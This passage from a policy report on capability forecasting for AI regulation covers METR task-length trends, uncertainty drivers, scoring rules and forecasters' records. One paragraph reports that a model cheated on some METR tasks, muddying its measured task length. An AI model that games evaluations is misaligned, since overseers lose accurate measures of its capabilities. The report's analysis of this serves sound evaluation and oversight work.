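A single date is open to the same criticism, because it rests on the same guesses and omits the uncertainty. The developer can reduce the appearance of precision by rounding its figures and disclosing the inputs behind them. If the AI Office thinks the doubling time is more likely to be between two and five months, it can rerun the calculation with that range. Switching to words would remove the appearance of precision but make the forecast harder to use, because one official may read "unlikely in the near term" as 5% within a year and another as 30% within three months.

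A forecast from 2026 shows both the danger and the benefit of stating a range. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest task length that would be measured with METR's methods at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, her median 24 and her 80th percentile about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called these numbers much too conservative. METR had just estimated the task length of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by December.

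The three numbers were less reliable than they looked. If the forecast followed a bell curve on a scale where each step is a doubling, it gave only about a 5% chance of passing 64 hours by the end of the year. But because Cotra had published numbers and reasoning, readers could see how far off the forecast was and why. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the median only to 24 to allow for the possibility that progress had sped up. A forecast of "substantial further progress" could not have been corrected in this way, but it would have been too vague to plan around.

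The objection is stronger when the measurement is in doubt. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a task length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the task length was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. With a threshold of 64 hours and task lengths doubling every four months, the crossing is ten months away on the lowest figure and has already happened on the other two. A smooth distribution over all three would hide the disagreement about how to count cheating. The developer should give a forecast for each way of counting and say which one fits the danger it is worried about.

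More ordinary modeling choices also affect the forecast. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). With a doubling time of four months, a 20% lower starting level would delay the crossing in the example by about 1.3 months. METR also found that its results were becoming more sensitive to modeling choices as models solved more of its tasks.

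Forecasters also have to say which tasks a forecast covers, because widening the range doesn't help if the regulator applies it to the wrong tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's use in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months if task length doubles every four months. A developer could give excellent percentiles for tidy test tasks while the regulator assumed that they described messy work inside a real company.

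### Ranges too wide to be useful

An honest range can be very wide. When Opus 4.6 came out, METR's 95% interval for its task length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. If task length doubles every four months, the model could have already passed a 64-hour threshold or been as much as 14 months away from it. An official might reasonably question how useful such a wide range is.

Whether the width of a forecast range matters depends on the decision. In the example, the 80% range is 7½ to 20 months. A filter that takes one month to build can wait under nearly every date in that range, and a safeguard that takes 20 months would probably be late even if work began today, so the width changes neither decision. It does matter for security work that takes nine months. If started today, that work would be late for the earliest date in the range and 11 months early for the latest.

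A wide range can also show where more evidence would help. If better tests confirmed that the true task length was 8 hours, the 80% range would shrink to 9 to 18 months, and the chance that the security is late would fall from 20% to 10%. Such tests may be more useful to a regulator than a second opinion on the trend, but they need to include long enough tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so a developer that relied on the same tasks could not have shown that its model had passed 64 hours. METR has since added longer tasks.

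Developers might also take advantage of being allowed to report uncertainty by giving a range so wide that it will almost never be wrong but gives the AI Office almost no information, such as "between one month and ten years". Percentiles make this harder because the company has to commit to a median. The regulator can also ask which assumption produces each end of the range. If the company can't describe a plausible way for the capability to arrive in one month, it has no good reason to include that possibility.

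### Events with no past frequency

Weather forecasters can say "70% chance of rain" because they have seen many similar days. Nobody has a record of many AI companies crossing the same dangerous threshold, so some people doubt that a probability of crossing it means anything.

One reply is that parts of the forecast have a history, even if the event doesn't. No model has crossed the 64-hour threshold in the example, but researchers have measured the task length of dozens of models since 2019 and can see how much the doubling time has varied. They also have records of how often data centres open late. The developer needs judgement to combine these records and decide whether the past is a good guide.

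Some steps have no useful history, such as estimating how much a model that can solve a given hacking problem would help real criminals. Other industries fill such gaps with structured expert judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on cyberattacks. They asked security experts to imagine a criminal group that has already broken into a large American company's systems and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated the chance if the criminals had an AI model that could solve a particular hacking problem but nothing harder. They did this for five problems, which had taken the fastest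 human teams between 7 minutes and 5½ hours to solve. Each expert made a private estimate, discussed it in a small group and then revised it. The discussion was meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement.

The experts put the group's chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model able to solve the hardest problems. These numbers are weak evidence about the real risk because the experts disagreed widely and had only 15 minutes per problem. Only seven of them answered every question, and the researchers dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The study estimated the effect of a capability rather than when it would arrive, though a developer could ask about dates in the same way.

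*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a later and more detailed procedure, in which each expert gives a confidence interval as well as a best guess. The experts follow the same steps of private estimate, discussion and revision, which are meant to reduce overconfidence, but over a longer period because there can be dozens of quantities to estimate. A developer that uses this method for a capability forecast should also give the regulator the individual answers, because an average can hide disagreement. If half the experts expect the crossing in about 6 months and the other half in about 24, the average is about 15 months, which none of them expects.

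## Naming what drives the uncertainty

Suppose two developers tell the AI Office that they see an 80% chance of crossing a capability threshold in 7½ to 20 months. One trusts its tests but doesn't know whether its new data centre will open on time. The other has all the computing power it needs but doubts that its tests show what its model can do. The AI Office couldn't tell from the ranges alone that it should ask the first developer for construction updates and the second for better tests. Nor could it tell that only the first forecast should change if the data centre opens six months late.

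An uncertainty driver is a named cause that could move the outcome away from the forecast. In the example used so far, a developer's best model has a task length of 8 hours, which is forecast to double every four months and reach the 64-hour threshold in 12 months. The security required at that threshold takes nine months to build. Six drivers could change when task length crosses the threshold, and a seventh could make the danger arrive before or after that point.

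### Computing power

Developers use computing power to train models and to run them (inference). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) shows that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

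Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if developers lengthen their training runs. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027.

Compute growth is easier to forecast than most drivers because large projects take years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer needs about six months to buy chips and one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre, and that a new chip factory takes four to five years. A regulator that knows what a company has ordered can therefore rule out some of the forecasts that assume the fastest compute growth.

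A slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay distant thresholds the most. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines the old seven-month doubling trend with OpenAI's projection of its own spending, under which growth slows from about 2028. In its forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Recent models have beaten the seven-month trend, so the delays are more informative than the dates. The forecast assumes that computing power limits research on algorithms, which rules out a large boost from AI systems doing that research.

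Extra inference compute lets a model work on a problem for longer or make more attempts. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms and training data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers disagree about how quickly this happens. Bengio and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year but can't rule out rates from twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, and another method in the same paper gives ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

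The estimates vary so much partly because companies often keep the size of their training runs secret, and because few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. Some methods also assume that every company has equally good software at any given time, which is false.

Efficiency gains can also depend on scale. In small experiments, an older design needed about 6 times as much computing power as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In runs 30 times larger, the older design needed 26 times as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch between these designs. If training runs stopped growing, measured efficiency might improve more slowly even if researchers had as many good ideas as before. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments were tiny compared with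 the training runs to which the researchers extrapolated.

The developer in the example doesn't need to know the past rate of efficiency improvement if it expects every trend to continue, because its four-month doubling time already includes those gains. It needs the rate to work out what happens when something changes. Researchers multiply computing power by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". In the example, the new crossing date is:

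months to the threshold = 12 × log(old yearly growth in effective compute) ÷ log(new yearly growth)

If growth in training power falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the crossing is delayed more when efficiency is improving slowly. If efficiency doubles every year, growth in effective compute falls from 10-fold to 5-fold, and the crossing moves from 12 months to about 17. If efficiency improves tenfold every year, growth in effective compute falls from 50-fold to 25-fold, and the crossing moves from 12 months to about 14½. The formula assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies task length by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues found this to be roughly true in two families of models, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

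### Improvement after training

Improvements made after the initial training can be large. Reasoning models, which developers train further to work through a problem before answering, first came out in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer.

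Some gains come suddenly. Bengio and colleagues note that models became much better at adding large numbers once people told them to work step by step. Before someone thought of that instruction, testers would have underestimated the same models, a problem known as under-elicitation.

Outsiders can't estimate this driver well, because companies publish little about how much computing power they use after initial training. A developer could show how its test results changed as it put in more effort. Suppose its model had a task length of 5 hours with standard tools, 7 hours after a week of improvements and 8 hours after a month. The result was still rising when the testers stopped, so the regulator should expect users to reach a task length of more than 8 hours. If the task length had been 8 hours after both a week and a month, there would be less reason to worry.

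### Noise and saturation in the tests

The 8-hour starting point depends on which tasks the testers chose. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that this choice often causes an error of up to a factor of two in either direction.

A few tasks can change an estimate substantially. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated task length was about 12 hours, but only about 7 when METR left out the tasks that are publicly available online. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspected that the model was good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involved.

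Saturation makes the problem worse. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve so many of its tasks that it can no longer measure how much they are improving. METR estimates task length by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. When there are few tasks the model can't do, small changes elsewhere in the data can move the estimate a lot. When METR changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, Opus 4.6's estimated task length fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, because the curve became steeper.

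METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and those times are noisy too. METR found that 80% of attempts fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions, researchers estimated the length, and 80% of those estimates fell within a factor of four. METR thinks this noise probably inflates the results of the best models. But ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction, since counting people's failed attempts raised task lengths by 28–47%.

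### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI systems can speed up the development of their successors by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. If the successors are better at research, progress may keep accelerating.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

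AI may help more with some parts of research than others. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers might therefore automate most of their programming while people still decide which experiments are worth running.

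A developer also has to avoid counting this driver twice. A doubling time measured on recent models already reflects AI's help in building them, so only further acceleration should change the forecast. This feedback matters much more for a distant threshold than for a near one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the three doublings in the example take 10.8 months instead of 12, and ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40.

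### Internal and public models

Kinniment and colleagues tested public models in METR's November update, but a developer may already be using a better model internally. Suppose the public model in the example has a task length of 8 hours and an unreleased model is three months ahead of it. With a four-month doubling time, the unreleased model's task length is about 13½ hours. A regulator who extrapolates from the public model will predict a crossing date three months too late.

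Outsiders need a lot of access to estimate this gap. According to Bot Mutiny, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. A developer could instead report the test results of its best internal model in a single line.

### From a test score to real harm

Even if the forecast is right about the 64 hours, it could be wrong about when the model becomes dangerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. Most tests also leave out difficulties that real attackers face, such as incomplete information and defenders who react. If these difficulties matter a lot, the model will become dangerous some time after it crosses the threshold.

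A dangerous capability could also arrive earlier than general task length suggests. Vanschoren (2025) warns in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that a model with unremarkable general scores may still help with a particular kind of attack. General task length is therefore a poor substitute for tests of the specific danger, and even those tests need checking against realistic trials.

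### What the developer knows best

A developer knows its own computing plans, its internal test results, how hard it tried to elicit a model's abilities, and how much of its research is done by AI. Disclosure is most useful for these drivers because outsiders can only guess at them.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives an example of that guessing. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI took this to mean perhaps 12 gigawatts, which implies that capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year. If OpenAI meant 10 gigawatts, the growth rate is 2.3-fold, and if it meant 15, the rate is 2.8-fold. OpenAI could give a regulator its actual capacity forecast in confidence.

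Developers know much less about which algorithms someone will discover next year, or about how well test results predict real harm. They should still state their assumptions, but the AI Office could reasonably ask every developer to use the same published range for these drivers. The remaining differences between their forecasts would then come from facts about each company.

Algorithmic efficiency belongs partly in both groups. Nobody knows how fast it will improve, but a developer can measure how much less computing power it needs today to match last year's model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that efficiency gains from techniques that companies keep secret are especially hard to forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips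 or researchers. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency improvement accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, and published estimates of that rate differed by a factor of about ten. Better data from developers would greatly improve these estimates.

### A driver table

The developer in the example could give the AI Office the following table. It assumes that training power grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. The ranges are illustrative, and the effects are rounded to the nearest month.

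| Driver | Assumed value | Plausible range | Effect on the 12-month date | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training power | 5-fold a year | 2.5- to 7-fold | 1 month earlier to 4 later | A data centre opens early or late |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year | 2- to 6-fold | 2 earlier to 2 later | A new test of how much computing power it takes to match last year's model |
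| Under-elicitation | Tests bring out everything | True task length up to 1.5 times the result | Up to 2 earlier | Users or outside testers get better results |
| Benchmark noise | 8 hours | 4 to 16 hours | 4 earlier to 4 later | Results on new, longer tasks |
| AI speeding up research | No further acceleration | Efficiency improves up to twice as fast | Up to 3 earlier | Internal scores rise faster than forecast |
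| Internal models | The tested model is the best | An untested model is up to 3 months ahead | Up to 3 earlier | First test results for the newer model |
| Link to real harm | Danger begins at 64 hours | 32 to 256 hours | Danger 4 earlier to 8 later | Trials on realistic networks |

The last row leaves the date of the 64-hour crossing where it is and moves the date of the danger.

The developer used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, calculating each effect by changing one driver and keeping the others at their assumed values. This method is easy to carry out and check, and its results can help the AI Office decide what to ask about first. The security measures take nine months to put in place, so they will be late if the crossing comes more than three months early. An error in the benchmark can make it come that early, but faster growth in training power can't do so alone. The office should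 therefore press for longer test tasks before it asks for more detail about the data centre.

### When drivers move together

Varying one factor at a time can miss dangerous combinations. In the table, the worst case for under-elicitation moves the crossing to about 9.7 months, and the fastest improvement in efficiency moves it to about 9.6. The security is ready in time if only one of these happens. If both happen, the crossing comes at about 7.7 months, before the security is ready.

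In Tadepalli's model, for example, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes able to do new kinds of research task quickly enough, which requires a certain ratio to be above 1. The ratio is 3.45 with the central inputs and stays above 1 when any single input is moved to the bad end of its range, so varying the inputs one at a time would suggest that the condition is safely met. But when Tadepalli varied all the inputs at once in a simulation, the ratio was 1 or lower in 15% of the runs.

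That simulation drew its inputs independently, but the problem is greater when one driver affects another. In the table, slowing the growth of training compute to 2.5-fold a year delays the crossing by four months, because efficiency keeps improving at its old rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so by their reasoning it would slow too, and the delay would be about nine months.

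A developer can deal with this by adding rows for drivers that are likely to move together. An "investment falls" row would combine slower growth in training power with slower improvement in efficiency and show a nine-month delay. An "AI takes over more research" row would combine faster improvement in efficiency with an internal model three months ahead, and show the crossing in about 6½ months, well before the security is ready.

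## How forecasts are scored and how accurate they have been

A developer can list every source of uncertainty and still give a range that is too narrow. A regulator can check for this by comparing the developer's past forecasts with what happened. Scoring rules turn the comparison into a number, and the best ones reward forecasters for reporting what they believe.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

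The developer in the running example estimated a 20% chance that its models would reach a task length of 64 hours within nine months. The forecast's score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if they do and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if they don't.

Suppose the developer believes 20% but reports 5% to look safer. If 20% is correct, the honest report has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. The false one has an expected score of about 0.18, and any report other than 20% would also do worse than 0.16. But four times out of five the event doesn't happen and the developer that reported 5% gets the better score, so it takes many forecasts to expose this kind of understatement.

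### Scoring percentiles and ranges

A quantile score does the same for percentiles. For the 10th percentile, the forecaster loses 0.9 points for each month that the event comes before the stated date and 0.1 points for each month that it comes after. For the 90th percentile, these penalties are reversed. For the median, the forecaster loses 0.5 points per month in either direction. The table shows the total penalties for three forecasts with the same median.

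| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, in months | Crossing at month 6 | Month 10 | Month 12½ | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7½, 12½, 20 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 11.0 |
| 11, 12½, 14 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| 1, 12½, 120 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 17.7 |

The narrow forecast in the second row scores best if the crossing comes close to its median and much worse if it doesn't. The forecast of "one month to ten years" has the worst score in each column, even though it contains every outcome in the table.

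Coverage, a simpler measure, is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten 80% ranges should expect two misses. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of four or more misses is about 12%, and the chance of five or more is about 3%, so five misses would be a good reason to distrust the ranges.

Ten forecasts are still a weak test. If a developer's "80%" ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time, the developer will still pass a test that allows up to four misses in ten about 63% of the time.

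The outcomes may not be independent either. The EU Code calls for estimates of four kinds of risk. With independent 80% ranges, all four would miss the actual outcomes only 0.16% of the time. If all four rest on the same guess about the pace of AI progress, they could all miss 20% of the time, and a regulator would see four misses that came from one mistake.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

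| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
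| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most people on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was further off. On the mathematics problem, Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, which results in a Brier score of 0.86.

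Todd made five formal forecasts with ranges. Two outcomes were already far above their ranges, and the other three were still within theirs. If these were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of five about 26% of the time, so two misses are not unusual. The size of the misses is more worrying, because the programming score was already more than double the forecast a year before the forecast date.

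Many of the errors also have the same cause. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who expected a return to the old trend would have been too low on nearly every test. The review therefore contains fewer independent errors than the number it lists. The review also shows that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

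### What the Forecasting Research Institute found

Forecasters were underestimating AI well before 2025. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters entered a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four AI benchmarks and competitions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had assigned 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

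The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So general pessimism about new technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year later. The 60% forecast still has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, because it was scored only on whether the event happened by 2040, not on how early it came. Asking the experts for percentiles for the date would have been a fairer test.

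In a later round of the panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants forecast the longest task length at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

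If task length had doubled every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 by the end of the year, which was the experts' median forecast. With a doubling every four months, it would have reached about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6, which had a range of about 5 to 9. The panelists may have reasoned differently, but the choice of trend could account for nearly all of the difference between their median and Todd's forecast.

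The panel also estimated when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median estimate was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If task length doubled every four months from the Mythos Preview figure, it would reach eight hours in about five and a half months.

### Extrapolating a trend instead

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, as might be expected if forecasters mostly go wrong by picking the wrong trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical forecaster's, but it didn't beat the rule either. This is only modest support for extrapolating AI progress, because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which are easier to predict by continuing the current trend.

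METR's task-length trend is the best-known formula of this kind for AI. The idea that task length grows exponentially has held up well, but METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about half the original seven months.

The change was hard to see as it happened. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5 had a task length of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. The old trend predicted about 6.4 hours for the newer model, but METR measured about 12. METR's margin of error was so wide that this one result was consistent with both the old trend and a far faster one, so a forecaster who waited for clear proof of a new trend would have recognized it months late.

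Official estimates have moved in the same direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing, found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports a newer British government estimate that cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. If a threshold is three doublings away, this revision alone cuts the forecast time to reach it from 24 months to 12.

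Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something forecast to take 12 months takes about 18. By July, with more data, they had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

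They graded their own forecast, but they had little reason to exaggerate its error. Todd, who relies on the team's estimates of the pace, considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) used METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic to calculate that AI's contribution to that speed-up was five months ahead of their scenario. All the team's forecasters now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, the one who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50%. In nine months, a team that follows the subject full time had gone from finding its scenario too fast to finding part of it too slow. If a developer updates its forecast only once a year, the forecast could be badly out of date for much of that year.

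### Seven months ahead of the trend

A forecast that extends a smooth trend can't predict a sudden jump. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear.

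In the running example, a jump of that size would bring the crossing forward to month 5, four months before the security is ready. The simulation used to produce the example's percentiles gave about a 2% chance of a crossing that early.

One model above the curve may be a lucky design or an early sign that the curve has become steeper. Later results make the second explanation more plausible. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. After a one-off jump, a developer should raise the starting level of its next forecast and keep the old doubling time. If progress has sped up, it should also shorten the doubling time.

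### Predicting thresholds and dangerous abilities

Regulators care more about whether a model will cross a threshold than about its benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that tested forecasts of both. The 421 respondents, mostly junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress, predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025.

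| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year of such rapid change, and one was too high. The largest error was on the hacking benchmark, which is the one most directly related to a dangerous ability.

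The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but they are close to what the EU Code asks developers to forecast.

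Those ratings reflect company decisions as well as facts about models. OpenAI first gave its "High" rating for biology as a precaution, so forecasters had to predict how cautious the company would be along with how its technology would develop. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. A developer that changes its categories can likewise make its own forecast impossible to score, unless it keeps reporting against the old wording.

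Forecasts about biology have been less accurate. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts and superforecasters did not expect certain dangerous capabilities before 2030. The institute's joint research with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that models already had some of them. The experts believed that these capabilities would raise the risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that safeguards such as screening DNA orders could bring it back close to its old level, but safeguards timed to their forecast would have come years too late.

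### Do developers forecast better than outsiders?

In Todd's comparison, the company leaders made smaller errors than every outside group. Murphy and colleagues had found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what these leaders were warning about. Events since then have moved closer to the leaders' warnings.

AI companies' public record on precise dates is still poor. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions. Three of the misses came from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is a small, unsigned project that selects the most publicized claims, so its tally is weak evidence of how well companies forecast in general.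 The tally is consistent with Todd's finding that leaders tend to predict dates that are too early.

None of this tests the forecasts that a regulator would receive. Chief executives speak publicly to investors and recruits as well as governments, and they rarely attach probabilities to their forecasts. Company staff who know about the next training run may forecast much better, but the leading developers' frameworks contain no dated capability forecasts to score.

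AI models could provide cheap forecasts for comparison. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically level with superforecasters on the benchmark. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that the benchmark is further from what decision-makers need than its leaderboard suggests. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in that view, but the caution is fair here because superforecasters have been among the least accurate groups at forecasting AI.

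### How wide the range should be

Outside forecasters have mostly underestimated AI capabilities, with exceptions that include the programming benchmark in the 2025 survey and the pace of *AI 2027*. A developer shouldn't respond by simply halving the time to every forecast date. Todd forecast more accurately after switching to the faster trend, so a developer that already uses that trend and also moves its median forecast earlier may be correcting the same error twice.

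Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts contributed about equally to the total variation in forecasts. A range based on one expert's uncertainty therefore captures only about half of the variance, and would have to be about √2 (1.4) times as wide to capture all of it. In the example, an 80% range of 7½ to 20 months would widen to roughly 6 to 24 months, if width is measured on a logarithmic scale. A crossing at five months, after a jump like that of Mythos Preview, would still fall outside the wider range.

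A developer with its own record can do better by dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait for each past forecast. Suppose it has ten such ratios, ranging from 0.4 to 1.6. If the next forecast resembles the earlier ones, its ratio has a 9 in 11 chance, or about 82%, of falling within that range. Multiplying the median of 12½ months by 0.4 and 1.6 gives a range of 5 to 20 months. Only the early end has changed, moving forward by two and a half months.

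This calculation assumes that the developer's past errors are a fair sample of its future ones. If all ten forecasts come from a period of steady progress, the range will be too narrow when the pace changes. Until developers have such a record, they could use the errors of outside forecasters over the same length of time. This would widen the range at both ends, moving the early end earlier by more than it moves the late end later.

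## Contingency plans for a forecast that proves wrong

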